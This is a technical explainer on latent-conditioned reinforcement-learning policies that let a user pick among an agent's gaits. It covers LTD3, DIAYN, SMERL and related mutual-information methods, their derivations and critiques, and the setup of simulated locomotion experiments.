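# Latent-variable policies that let a user choose among an agent's behaviours

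## Background: a policy with an extra input that selects behaviour

A latent-conditioned policy is a controller that receives one extra input, the latent variable, along with its readings of the world. Changing the value of that input makes the same controller behave differently. For example, a simulated robot might walk on two legs at one value and hop on one leg at another, at the same speed both times. The pairing of values and gaits emerges during training instead of being set in advance, and a user discovers it afterwards by trying values and watching the result.

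The idea is used in reinforcement learning, where an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, improves by trial and error against a numerical score. The score usually doesn't fully determine the behaviour. For example, a formula that rewards walking at a certain speed usually leaves open how to walk. The extra input lets a person choose among the remaining possibilities without writing a new formula. Osa, Tangkaratt and Sugiyama (2021) trained simulated walking and hopping machines with such an input in *Discovering Diverse Solutions in Deep Reinforcement Learning by Maximizing State-Action-Based Mutual Information*. They named their algorithm LTD3 because it adds a latent variable to TD3, a standard algorithm.

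### A two-legged walker and its reward

*Walker2D*, a standard test problem from the Farama Foundation, simulates a flat figure with a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, joined by six hinges. At each step of 0.008 simulated seconds, the controller receives the state, s, which consists of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the six joint angles, and nine velocities. It then outputs the action, a, which consists of six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the hinges. The policy is the rule for choosing an action given the state, here a neural network, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. An episode is one attempt at walking. It lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, but ends early if the figure falls, meaning that its torso drops below a height of 0.8 or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees).

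At each step a formula gives the agent a number, the task reward. In the version that Osa and colleagues used, the formula is

reward = 1 + min(speed, 2) − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques).

The constant 1 rewards the agent for staying upright. The middle term rewards forward speed up to 2 metres per second, with no extra reward for going faster, and the last term is a small penalty for effort. The return is the sum of these rewards over the episode, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, as in the LTD3 experiments, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of its value. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return.

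The reward has no term for the knees or for how many feet should touch the ground, which is considered good practice in the field. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, advises designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it.

Under the walker's formula, an agent that stays up and never drops below 2 metres per second earns 3 points per step, minus a penalty for effort. The penalty is 0.006 per step with six torques at full strength. Over 1,000 steps, without discounting, the highest possible total is therefore 3,000, and the most wasteful gait that holds the speed loses 6 points, or 0.2 percent. Real gaits lose somewhat more, since the walker has to accelerate from a standstill and its speed may dip within each stride. Even so, a hop, a shuffle and a long-legged walk can all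 earn very similar totals.

The ties result partly from how the experimenters set the reward. The usual Walker2D task rewards speed without limit, so a faster gait scores higher than a slower one. Osa and colleagues capped the reward for speed to show that many solutions exist, as Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) had done in *One Solution is Not All You Need*.

Ordinary training produces one of these gaits, and chance plays a large part in which one. The network starts from random weights and explores by random variation, so two runs with identical settings can diverge early. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), a single algorithm trained simulated machines from 100 random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. On some seeds the humanoid hopped on one leg, and on others it walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion.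 Those gaits appeared on seeds where learning was slow, so they are better evidence that chance selects the gait than that all gaits earn equal reward. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) comes closer to showing that they do. Its humanoid earned reward mainly for forward speed, its gaits differed markedly between seeds under the same settings, and for every type of terrain several of the resulting agents performed well.

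### One network for many gaits

One remedy is to train and keep many policies. *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, sorts policies for Walker2D and three other machines into a grid by average speed and by the share of time the feet touch the ground, and keeps only the policy with the highest return in each cell. Such a collection is finite, and someone has to decide beforehand which features of a gait define the grid.

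A latent-conditioned policy represents all of the agent's behaviours in one network. It is written π(a|s,z), the probability of taking action a in state s when the latent input has the value z. In LTD3's network, z passes through its own layer and is then combined with the state, and all later layers are shared across values of z. Training draws z from a prior distribution, p(z). Osa and colleagues made this prior uniform so that no value is favoured in training.

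At the start of each episode, the training program draws a z from the prior and keeps it until the episode ends. With z fixed, π(a|s,z) is an ordinary policy, so each value of z stands for one complete way of acting. A gait is a pattern over many steps, so if z changed every 0.008 seconds, it would only add noise to the torques, and no value would correspond to a hop or a walk. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the benefit of having several behaviours with a forest that has several paths through it. If something blocks the shortest path, an agent that learned only that one fails, but an agent that learned several can switch to another.

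The latent input z has two main forms. A categorical z takes one of a few separate values, which have no order, so the second is not between the first and the third. A continuous z takes any value in a range such as [−1, 1] and can have several dimensions. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) listed both forms, along with a string of n binary values that yields 2^n combinations. They expected nearby values of a continuous input to produce similar policies in practice.

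A user can try every value of a categorical input but only a sample of the values of a continuous one. However, the designer of a categorical input has to guess how many behaviours there are to find. Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave as advantages of a continuous input that it avoids this guess and allows interpolation between skills. Osa and colleagues trained a one-legged hopper with both kinds of input. The categorical input changed the gait abruptly, while the continuous input changed a joint angle gradually.

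### Why return alone lets the policy ignore the input

A policy can take z as an input and still ignore it. If training finds a good gait while the weights leading from z are close to zero, the walker moves the same way at every value of z and collects nearly the full return each time. A policy with a different good gait for each z could at best equal that score. The return is averaged over draws of z and has no term that rewards different behaviour for different draws, so it does not push the weights away from zero. Sharing layers across values of z probably favours a single gait further, since an improvement found at one value changes the layers used for all the others.

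Osa and colleagues give this possibility as their reason for going beyond return. Hausman and colleagues describe the same failure in imitation learning, where an agent copies demonstrations and has no reward function. They trained a second network to infer the latent value from the agent's states and actions. When that network's error stayed high or rose, the policy had collapsed to executing the same skill whatever the latent value.

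### Mutual information

That test, whether an observer could work out z from the behaviour, has an exact counterpart in information theory. The uncertainty about a variable is its entropy, H(z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). The mutual information between z and a gait g is the amount by which seeing the gait reduces that uncertainty:

I(z; g) = H(z) − H(z|g),

where H(z|g) is the average uncertainty about z that remains once the gait is known. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

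In a simple example, z is a categorical variable with two equally likely values, A and B, and the agent is a walker that either hops or walks. Before anyone sees the walker, the uncertainty about z is log 2 = 0.693 nats, or one bit. How much watching the walker reduces this uncertainty depends on the policy.

| What the walker does | Uncertainty about z after seeing the gait | Mutual information |
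|---|---|---|
| Always hops for A, always walks for B | 0 | 0.693 nats |
| Keeps to that pairing in nine episodes out of ten | 0.325 nats | 0.368 nats |
| Walks for both A and B | 0.693 nats | 0 |
| Hops or walks at random, whatever z is | 0.693 nats | 0 |

The walker in the last row often uses both of its gaits, but z carries no information about which will appear, so setting z gives a user no control. Mutual information is high only if behaviour varies across values of z and is predictable at each value. In the second row, even one exception in ten reduces mutual information by almost half.

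Extra values of z give the user more choice only if they lead to new outcomes. Gregor and colleagues give an example with three values, where one always leads to a first outcome and the other two always lead to a second. Because the agent can bring about only two outcomes, the mutual information between z and the outcome cannot exceed log 2 = 0.693 nats, whereas three distinguishable outcomes would allow up to log 3 = 1.099 nats.

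*Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) uses an equivalent formulation for policies, based on the mutual information between the latent input and the action in a given state.

The mutual information in *Behavioral Mode Discovery* measures how far, on average, the action probabilities at one value of z diverge from the probabilities averaged over all values. If z hardly affects the actions, these probabilities are nearly equal and the mutual information is close to zero.

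A walking agent's gaits are not labelled "hop" or "walk", so in practice something measurable has to represent the gait. Osa and colleagues use state-action pairs, and they train the policy to increase both the return and the mutual information between these pairs and the latent variable z. Because they cannot compute the mutual information exactly, they approximate it using a second network that estimates z.

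### Origins in image generation and skill discovery

The technique began in image generation with *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016). The paper built on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images from random noise while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *InfoGAN* set aside a few of the random inputs as a "latent code" and rewarded the generator for keeping the code recoverable from the image. On handwritten digits, it used a ten-way categorical code and two continuous codes between −1 and 1. Changing the categorical code mostly switched from one digit to another, while changing the continuous codes gradually altered slant and width, even at values up to twice as large as any in training. In a separate run with only the ten-way code, the mutual information between code and image rose quickly to about 2.30 nats, which is log 10, the maximum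 for ten equally likely values. An ordinary generative adversarial network with the same code showed little mutual information, because its generator was not rewarded for using the code.

Later in 2016, Gregor and colleagues applied the principle to agents. Their latent input selected an "option", a policy that also determines when it stops. The agent earned an intrinsic reward, one that does not come from any task, when a second network could infer the option from the final state. In a small grid world with 30 options, the agent learned to end different options in different places.

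*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) extended this to simulated bodies with a method known as DIAYN. Its second network evaluated every state rather than only the last, so the agent got more frequent feedback. DIAYN also kept the prior fixed and uniform, so all skills stayed in training. Gregor and colleagues had let the prior adapt, but in Eysenbach and colleagues' comparison on a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah", the adaptive prior soon sampled only a handful of skills, because the more distinctive ones got more practice and crowded out the rest. With DIAYN, the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips, all without any task reward. It also learned to fall over, because falling is as distinguishable as running.

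Kumar and colleagues, and then Osa and colleagues, restored the task reward so that the values of z would select among different ways of doing the same task. The combination is still in use. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) combines task success with mutual information to generate varied training data for robots, and *UpSkill* (2026) adapts the approach of DIAYN and its predecessors to language models.

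## How the latent input is trained to matter

Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for a simulated walker, because it depends on the posterior, p(z|x), which is the probability of a value of z given x, where x is a state or a state-action pair. By Bayes' rule, the posterior depends on how often the policy produces x at every value of z, and those frequencies depend on the whole network and the simulator's physics. The second network in DIAYN, LTD3 and most related methods, called the posterior model, therefore approximates p(z|x) with q(z|x).

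### A lower bound on mutual information

Using a guess in place of the true posterior can make the mutual information look too small, but never too large. The proof starts from the definition, I(z; x) = H(z) − H(z|x). Since H(z|x) is the average of −log p(z|x), the definition is the same as

I(z; x) = H(z) + E[log p(z|x)],

where E stands for the average over the values of z drawn in training and the behaviour that follows from them. Adding and subtracting log q(z|x) inside the average changes nothing:

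I(z; x) = H(z) + E[log q(z|x)] + E[log p(z|x) − log q(z|x)].

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, averaged over x. It measures how far the guess is from the truth, and it is never negative. The reason is Jensen's inequality: the average of log(q/p) is at most the log of the average of q/p, which is log 1 = 0. Dropping the term can therefore only lower the right-hand side, which leaves the variational lower bound:

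I(z; x) ≥ H(z) + E[log q(z|x)].

The bound falls short of the mutual information by exactly the divergence, so the two are equal when the posterior model is perfect.

For the walker that hops for A and walks for B in nine episodes out of ten, the mutual information between the latent input and the gait is 0.368 nats. The posterior model takes the gait as input and assigns some probability to the latent value that usually goes with it.

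| Probability given to the usual value | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.142 nats |
| 0.9 | 0.368 nats |
| 0.99 | 0.224 nats |
| 0.999 | 0.001 nats |

The bound reaches the true figure only when the model assigns the correct probability, 0.9. It misses most of the information if the model is underconfident or overconfident. In the overconfident case, this is because the one episode in ten that breaks the pattern incurs a large penalty.

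With a fixed prior, H(z) is constant, so training only has to raise E[log q(z|x)]. The posterior model raises it by predicting z more accurately, which narrows the gap between the bound and the mutual information. The policy raises it by making z easier to infer from behaviour, which increases the mutual information itself. Eysenbach and colleagues call this a cooperative game and expect it to be more stable than adversarial training, in which one network gains what the other loses. Because either model can raise the bound, a rise during training may mean that behaviour has become more varied, or only that the posterior model has become better at inferring z from unchanged behaviour.

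### What the posterior model outputs

For a categorical z, the posterior model ends in a softmax layer. The network produces one score for each value of z, and the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

q(z = k|x) = exp(score of k) / Σ exp(score of j), summed over all values j.

If z has three possible values with scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first value gets a probability of 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. If z really had the first value, log q is −0.24. If it had one of the others, log q is −2.24, which is worse than the −1.10 from an even guess. Raising log q is ordinary classifier training with z as the label, and nobody has to label the data because the training program drew z itself.

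For a continuous z, Osa and colleagues use a factored Gaussian, a bell curve for each dimension of z with no correlation between dimensions. If the curve for dimension i has mean m_i and standard deviation σ_i, then

log q(z|x) = −Σ [ (z_i − m_i)² / (2σ_i²) + log σ_i + ½ log 2π ].

The first part is a squared error, which is small when the model's estimate m_i is close to the z_i that the program drew. The second part rewards a narrow curve, but a curve that is too narrow magnifies every error.

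A categorical z can carry information equal to at most the logarithm of its number of values, but a continuous z has no such limit. For one dimension drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], a posterior model with a typical error of 0.1 gives a bound of about 1.58 nats. Cutting the error to 0.01 raises the bound to about 3.88 nats, and each further tenfold reduction adds 2.30 nats.

A Gaussian also has only one peak. If a walker moved in the same way at z = −0.8 and z = 0.8, the best-fitting Gaussian would be centred on 0, a value that might belong to a different gait. A softmax, by contrast, can give a probability of one half to each of two categories. When z has both a continuous and a categorical part, LTD3 uses a Gaussian for the continuous part and a softmax for the categorical part.

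### States alone, or states and actions

DIAYN's posterior model takes only the state as input. Eysenbach and colleagues chose this because an outside observer cannot see an action that has no effect. In their example, a robot arm grips a cup, and if the cup doesn't move, an observer can't tell how hard the arm is gripping it. A posterior model that also received the forces as input could distinguish two skills that look identical.

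Osa and colleagues give the posterior model the action as well as the state, and they justify this with a small decision problem. The agent can take either of two actions in each state, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever it visits state S1 or S4. Two different policies are optimal. Both visit all the states equally often, and they differ only in the actions they take. The posterior model therefore needs the action to tell them apart, and maximizing I(s; z), which depends only on states and the latent variable, doesn't encourage the agent to learn both.

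In a ring of four rooms, z selects with equal probability between a policy that walks clockwise and one that walks anticlockwise. Each policy spends a quarter of its time in every room, so the room alone gives no information about z, and I(s; z) = 0. The room and the next step together determine z, so I(s,a; z) = log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

An identity known as the chain rule gives the exact difference between the two quantities:

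I(s,a; z) = I(s; z) + I(a; z|s).

The extra term, I(a; z|s), is the information about z that the action adds once the state is known. LTD3 is trained to increase it. DIAYN's full objective subtracts it, so that skills have to differ in the states they reach. DIAYN also adds H(a|s), the overall randomness of the actions. Subtracting I(a; z|s) from this leaves H(a|s,z), the randomness of the actions within each skill. Eysenbach and colleagues want that randomness to be high because a skill that acts at random and remains recognisable has to keep well away from the states that other skills visit.

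This disagreement also explains the choice of base algorithm. DIAYN uses soft actor-critic, which rewards a policy for random actions. Osa and colleagues chose TD3, which has a deterministic policy, because randomness at a given z would reduce the information the actions carry about z.

Neither choice suits every task. Osa and colleagues accept that states are enough when the skills are walking to different places, since the position already identifies the skill. Their own tasks are about different ways of walking, and they expect actions to be informative there. Even so, the advantage of including actions may be modest, because the walker's state includes its joint angles and velocities, which also differ between a hop and a walk. The cup example also counts against LTD3, which can get credit for differences in torque that barely change the motion.

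### Two routes from the guess to the policy

DIAYN and LTD3 are both actor-critic algorithms. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network, Q(s,a,z), that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy with the same z. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated returns. The two methods differ in whether the posterior model's prediction passes through the critic.

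In DIAYN the guess becomes an intrinsic reward at every step:

r(s,z) = log q(z|s) − log p(z).

With N equally likely skills, log p(z) is −log N, so the reward is log N when the posterior model assigns probability 1 to the correct skill, and 0 when it assigns every skill the same probability. For ten skills, the reward is 1.61 when the correct skill is assigned a probability of one half, and 2.30 when it is assigned a probability of 1.

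The term log p(z) affects how long an episode lasts, even though the policy can't change it. For a categorical z, log q is never above zero. Without subtracting log p(z), the agent would receive a negative reward at every step and would do best to end the episode as soon as possible, which for a walker means falling over. Subtracting it makes the reward non-negative whenever the posterior model does at least as well as chance, so the walker gains by staying upright. Osa and colleagues give the intrinsic reward of SAC-DIAYN, their DIAYN-based comparison method, as log q(z|s) alone. With 25 skills and a posterior that gives each the same probability, that formula yields −3.2 points a step instead of 0, while walking at full speed yields at most 3. If their code matched the formula, large weights on the intrinsic reward would have encouraged early falls.

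DIAYN's critic predicts a sum of future rewards, so an action can get credit for differences between skills that appear much later. Eysenbach and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that starts in a narrow hallway leading to a large room. The skills overlap in the hallway and receive little reward there, but the agent learns to continue into the room, where the skills have space to separate.

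LTD3 does not turn the guess into a reward. Its policy is a function, a = μ(s,z), that gives one definite action. The training program puts that action into the posterior model and asks how log q(z|s,a) would change if the action changed slightly. It then carries the answer back into the policy's weights, θ, by the chain rule of calculus:

∇_θ log q = ∇_a log q(z|s,a) × ∇_θ μ(s,z).

In an example with one joint and one latent dimension, the posterior model estimates z as five times the torque, with a standard deviation of 0.5. At z = 0.8 the policy applies a torque of 0.1, so the estimate is 0.5, which is too low. The slope of log q with respect to the torque is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.25 × 5 = 6, so the update increases the torque. At z = −0.8 with a torque of −0.1, the slope is −6 and the update decreases the torque. The two behaviours become more different, the posterior model adjusts to the new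 torques, and the process repeats.

The posterior model can give the policy a direct gradient only if the model takes the action as an input. The program can differentiate the policy network, but it has no formula for how the policy's weights affect later states in the simulator. If the model's only inputs are states, its output has to train the policy through a critic.

### LTD3 step by step

LTD3 has a policy network, two critics and a posterior model. It also keeps a replay buffer, a store of up to a million past steps. Training proceeds as follows:

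1. The program draws a z for the episode.
2. At each step, the policy computes an action from s and z, and the program adds random noise so that the agent explores. The buffer stores the state, the action, the next state s′, the task reward and z.
3. The program draws 256 stored steps at random and updates both critics. The target for each is r + γ × min(Q₁, Q₂), where slowly updated copies of the two critics evaluate the next state and the action the policy would take there, plus a little noise. Taking the lower of the two estimates counteracts the tendency of critics to be too optimistic.
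4. On every second step, the program changes the policy to increase the first critic's estimate of the return.
5. On every fourth step, it changes the policy and the posterior model together to increase the weighted average of log q(z|s, μ(s,z)).

The critics use the same z for the current and the next action, so they estimate the value of following one gait for the rest of the episode, which is how a user would run the policy.

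In any four steps, the critics are updated four times, the policy is updated twice to increase return, and the policy and posterior model are updated once to increase mutual information. Osa and colleagues write the objective as return plus α times mutual information, but the formulas they optimize leave out α. The balance between performance and diversity therefore depends largely on how often each update runs. They found that more frequent information updates gave more varied behaviour and lower returns.

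Step 5 takes states that earlier versions of the policy added to the buffer and recomputes the action in each one with the current policy. This uses data efficiently because each stored state can serve many updates.

### Keeping the task in view

An agent rewarded only for making its behaviours distinguishable could learn ten different ways to fall over. The simplest way to prevent this is to reward the agent with a weighted sum, the task reward plus β times the intrinsic reward. However, the agent can then sacrifice task reward to gain intrinsic reward. Suppose that β is 0.5 and a walker slows down by half a metre per second, which loses it 0.5 points a step. If the unusual slow gait raises the posterior model's probability for the right z from 0.3 to 0.9, the agent gains 0.5 × log 3 = 0.55 points, more than it lost. A smaller β prevents this trade but gives the policy less incentive to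 use z. Osa and colleagues tried several weights for SAC-DIAYN and found none that matched LTD3 in both quality and diversity.

Kumar and colleagues replaced the trade with a threshold in their method, SMERL. They ask for the greatest mutual information between z and the trajectory τ, the full sequence of states and actions, on the condition that the return at every z stays within a margin ε of the optimum, R*. In practice the reward at each step is

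r_task + α × [log q(z|s) − log p(z)] if the return is at least R* − ε,

and r_task alone otherwise. On the walker, with R* = 3,000 and a margin of 10 percent, an episode at a steady 1.8 metres per second earns about 2,800 points and qualifies for the diversity reward. An episode at 1.6 metres per second earns about 2,600 and does not, however unusual the gait.

The threshold stops the agent from adopting a poor gait to increase diversity, but it requires knowing R* in advance. Kumar and colleagues therefore first train a separate SAC agent and take its best return as the optimum. This adds a full training run, and if that agent does badly, the threshold is too low. The rule also does little to protect performance above the threshold. Osa and colleagues ran SMERL with a diversity weight of 10. With that weight and five equally likely skills, perfect recognition of the skill would add 16 points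 a step, compared with at most 3 from the task, so an agent above the threshold has a strong incentive to give up return until it falls to the threshold.

In SMERL's published derivation, Kumar and colleagues incorrectly state that the sum of I(s_t; z) over all steps is a lower bound on I(τ; z), the information the whole trajectory contains about z. If z has two equally likely values and every state reveals which one is active, that sum is 693 nats over 1,000 steps, but the trajectory can contain at most 0.693 nats about z. The average over steps is a valid bound, because a trajectory includes all its states and so contains at least as much information about z as any one of them. The algorithm remains valid, since dividing by the number of steps only rescales α.

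LTD3 needs no separate run to find the optimum. It gives each stored step a weight that grows with the critic's estimate, so that the information update concentrates on steps that promise a high return. The target is a Boltzmann distribution, in which the weight is proportional to exp(Q(s,a,z)). The program divides each exponential by the sum over the 256 steps in the batch:

Ŵ = exp(Q) / Σ exp(Q).

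Exponentials of critic values vary enormously. A walker earning 3 points a step has a value near 300 when γ is 0.99, and if the values at two steps differ by only 5, one weight is 148 times the other. Osa and colleagues limit the variance by clipping the weights to between 0.7 and 1.3.

Taken literally, these formulas almost cancel the weighting. The 256 weights in a batch sum to 1, so at most one of them can exceed 0.7. At least 255 steps therefore get a weight of exactly 0.7, and the remaining one gets at most 1, so the upper limit of 1.3 never applies. A step that leads to a fall and a step in a good stride would nearly always count the same, and the weighting would mainly shrink the information update by 30 percent.

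The clipping range makes more sense if the code multiplies the normalised weights by 256 so that they average 1, but the paper's formulas don't include this factor. Even with it, the exponential is so steep that most weights would probably be either 1.3, for a few steps with very high estimates, or 0.7, for the rest. Osa and colleagues report that importance weights made learning more efficient, especially for the hopper. Under the printed formulas, that improvement would have to come from the smaller update or the one favoured step in a batch, rather than from a general preference for good gaits.

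Another problem is that the critic's estimate depends on the walker's current state as well as its gait. A walker that has just started from rest has a lower value than one in full stride, even with the same z. Weighting by value therefore favours some steps in an episode over others, whereas SMERL's rule treats them all alike.

Osa and Harada (2024), in *Discovering Multiple Solutions from a Single Task in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, later adapted the approach to offline learning, in which the agent has only a fixed set of recorded steps and cannot try anything new. Their objective still has an explicit weight, λ. It adds λ times I(z; s,a) to a measure of how good the actions are, and a constraint keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The recordings don't include z, so the posterior model assigns a value to each recorded step, and training alternates between improving the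 policy for those values and revising the values to suit the policy. The instructions for their public code list a separate setting for the information term's learning rate, with a value of 0.2 for the ant tasks, which suggests that the balance still needs adjusting by hand. The code implements only the offline method, so it doesn't show how LTD3 scaled its weights.

*DGPO* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) sets thresholds for both return and diversity. While diversity is below its threshold, the agent earns only the intrinsic reward. Once the behaviours are different enough, the agent earns the task reward instead, and the intrinsic reward resumes when the task return reaches its own threshold. Separate critics estimate the two kinds of return. The intrinsic reward compares the true z with the value most easily confused with it, rather than with all values together, so a high average difference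 can't conceal a pair of similar behaviours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that applying both constraints at once only approximates the two problems they set out to solve.

### When a diversity reward discourages exploration

All of these rules depend on the agent finding good behaviour at some point, and a diversity reward can make that less likely. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* describes this problem for robots that earn a task reward only when they complete the task. The posterior model learns from states the agent has already visited, so it has no basis for predicting the skill in a new state, and the diversity reward drops. If the route to success leads through new states, the agent loses diversity reward along the whole route and gets no task reward until it succeeds. Training then favours staying where the skills are already easy to tell apart.

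*Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) had already derived the size of this effect for agents with no task reward. With N skills and perfect estimates, an agent can receive a reward of up to log N in a familiar state but receives 0 in a state it has never visited. The paper also reports the effect in a two-dimensional maze with narrow passages, where the skills from existing methods mostly spread out within the first room and reached hardly any states that a policy with random weights did not also reach.

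When success is the only task reward, the diversity weight β must be very small to avoid the problem. For a rough estimate, suppose that there are ten skills, that the agent receives the full diversity reward of 2.30 per step in familiar states, and that reaching success takes 50 steps through unfamiliar ones. With γ = 0.99, the agent gives up about 91β points of diversity reward over those steps. Success is worth 1 point, or about 0.6 after discounting, so it outweighs the lost diversity reward only if β is below about 0.007. This estimate ignores the many failed attempts before the first success.

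*Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* notes that the agent may also learn distinct but useless behaviours, such as reaching for several different wrong objects. The method therefore looks for diversity only among successful attempts. It first sorts states from human demonstrations into patterns, each with its own value of z. It then trains a policy to imitate each pattern, and finally improves that policy using the task reward alone. Because the policy already responds to z by the last stage, each pattern can improve from its own starting point without a reward for diversity. This depends on demonstrations that contain several ways of succeeding.

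The argument is weaker for the walker, which earns reward for speed at every step and so gets some immediate return for trying a better gait. SMERL also avoids part of the problem, because it gives no diversity reward until a return is near the optimum. LTD3 avoids it by keeping the log q term out of the critic, so the agent earns no bonus for staying in familiar states. It also earns none for reaching new ones, so exploration depends on the noise added to its actions.

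### Is LTD3's gradient unbiased?

Osa and colleagues give a theoretical reason for keeping log q out of the critic. The critic network has errors, so a gradient passed through it is generally biased, meaning wrong on average. LTD3 instead calculates the gradient of log q(z|s,a) directly, and they describe the result as an unbiased gradient of the lower bound.

This is correct only if the states are held fixed. A change in the policy's weights has two effects: the walker acts differently in a given state, and it then reaches different states. If ρ_θ(s|z) is the distribution of states that the policy visits at a given z, the full gradient has a term for each effect:

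∇_θ E[log q] = E[∇_θ log q(z|s, μ(s,z))] + E[log q(z|s, μ(s,z)) × ∇_θ log ρ_θ(s|z)].

LTD3 computes the first term and omits the second. Suppose a slightly stronger push-off would make the walker hop unmistakably half a second later. The information update gives the push-off no credit for that hop, and changes the torque only if the torque itself, in that state, makes z easier to guess.

Osa and colleagues define their mutual information over the states in the replay buffer. If those states are treated as fixed, the second term disappears and the claim holds, apart from the effect of the weights. But a user who sets z and runs the trained policy sees the states that this policy produces, and the gradient is incomplete for mutual information over those states. In Osa and Harada's offline version, the problem setting imposes this omission because the recorded states are fixed during training.

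DIAYN's critic estimates the missing term, though with errors. Osa and colleagues question whether it should, because the lower bound is an average of log q, not a discounted sum over future steps. However, the two are proportional if the average is taken over the discounted distribution of visited states. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* defines this distribution by giving the state at step t a weight of (1 − γ)γ^t, so the average is exactly (1 − γ) times the expected discounted sum. Maximizing the sum therefore maximizes the bound, with earlier states counting for more.

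Their other argument is that training the posterior model is maximum likelihood estimation, which they call unbiased. But maximum likelihood estimates can be biased, as with the estimate of a Gaussian's variance, which is too low on average in small samples. Even an unbiased estimate of the posterior model's parameters would not make the policy's gradient unbiased.

The importance weights also introduce bias. Dividing them by their sum over one batch makes the average slightly wrong, and clipping them moves the result much further from the Boltzmann distribution they are meant to represent. Under the printed formulas, nearly every weight equals 0.7, so the gradient is a badly biased estimate of the weighted objective's gradient but points in almost exactly the same direction as the unweighted objective's gradient.

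LTD3 avoids the critic's errors about future recognisability by ignoring the future, which introduces an error of its own. It still relies on the critic for the return. Osa and colleagues found more diverse behaviour with LTD3 than with a variant that passed log q(z|s,a) through the critic as a reward. This comparison can't isolate the effect of bias, because the variant also looks ahead and its policy receives the information signal at every policy update instead of every fourth step.

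## The walking experiments: scores and gaits

Osa and colleagues tested LTD3 to see whether one network would learn several good gaits for each simulated body, and whether z would select among them. The five bodies were a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a humanoid, a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant. They trained each agent for three million steps, and every 5,000 steps they recorded its average return over ten test episodes without exploration noise. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

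### Five bodies with a capped reward

For each body, the reward stops rising above a certain speed. The figures below leave out the penalties for effort and for hard contact with the ground.

| Body | Speed cap | Highest reward per step | Reward per step for standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 m/s | 2 | 1 |
| Walker | 2 m/s | 3 | 1 |
| Humanoid | 4 m/s | 6 | 5 |
| Half-cheetah | 1 m/s | 1 | 0 |
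| Ant | 1 m/s | 2 | 1 |

The cap also gives a hopper travelling at 1.5 metres per second the same speed reward as one travelling at 1, so some of the variety that LTD3 finds may be in speed. Osa and colleagues also removed the half-cheetah's effort penalty, so all its gaits that hold 1 metre per second earn the same total reward.

Kumar and colleagues had set the cap at 5 metres per second for both the hopper and the walker. More gaits can reach 1 or 2 metres per second than can reach 5, so the lower caps probably gave LTD3 more good gaits to find.

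The humanoid earns little extra reward for walking. The formula multiplies its speed by a quarter, so speed adds at most 1 point to the 5 points for staying upright. Standing still earns the humanoid five-sixths of its maximum reward, compared with only a third for the walker.

### The competing methods

The two main baselines were SMERL, which rewards diversity only when the return is close to the optimum, and SAC-DIAYN, which adds the diversity reward at every step. In the main comparison, all three methods used a continuous two-dimensional z, with z0 and z1 each between −1 and 1. Kumar and colleagues had tested SMERL on walking tasks with a z that took five categorical values, so the continuous z was a new setting for it.

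Osa and colleagues also took the baselines' diversity-reward weights, 10 for SMERL and 0.5 for SAC-DIAYN, from Kumar and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues had trained policies with a single seed on one task, in which a half-cheetah runs to a goal, and then tested them with an obstacle in the way. They chose the weights whose policies handled the obstacle best, which may not be the weights that produce the most varied gaits. Osa and colleagues report a further search over weights for SAC-DIAYN but not for SMERL, so a better-tuned SMERL might have scored higher.

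### How the diversity score works

The diversity score comes from Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), who trained populations of separate agents to behave differently from one another in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each policy, list the actions that it takes in a sample of states. A walker has six torques, so 1,000 states give a list of 6,000 numbers.
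2. For each pair of policies, measure the distance d between their lists and convert it into a similarity, k = exp(−d²/2h²). The constant h, called the length scale, sets how large a distance has to be to count as a real difference.
3. Arrange the similarities in a square matrix, with a 1 on the diagonal because every policy is identical to itself. The score is the determinant of this matrix.

With two policies, the matrix has rows (1, k) and (k, 1), and its determinant is 1 − k². If the policies are one length scale apart, k is exp(−½) = 0.607 and the score is 1 − 0.607² = 0.632.

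| Distance in length scales | Similarity, k | Score for two policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.221 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.982 |

With three or more policies, the determinant is zero if any two are identical, because the matrix then has two equal rows. A hop, a walk and an exact copy of the walk would score 0, even though the average distance between them is large. Parker-Holder and colleagues chose the determinant for this reason. Training for average distance can produce a few widely separated clusters of near-copies. In their example, a small decision problem has five best policies. Five successful agents have a determinant above zero only if they include all five policies, but a population with a duplicate can have a larger average distance.

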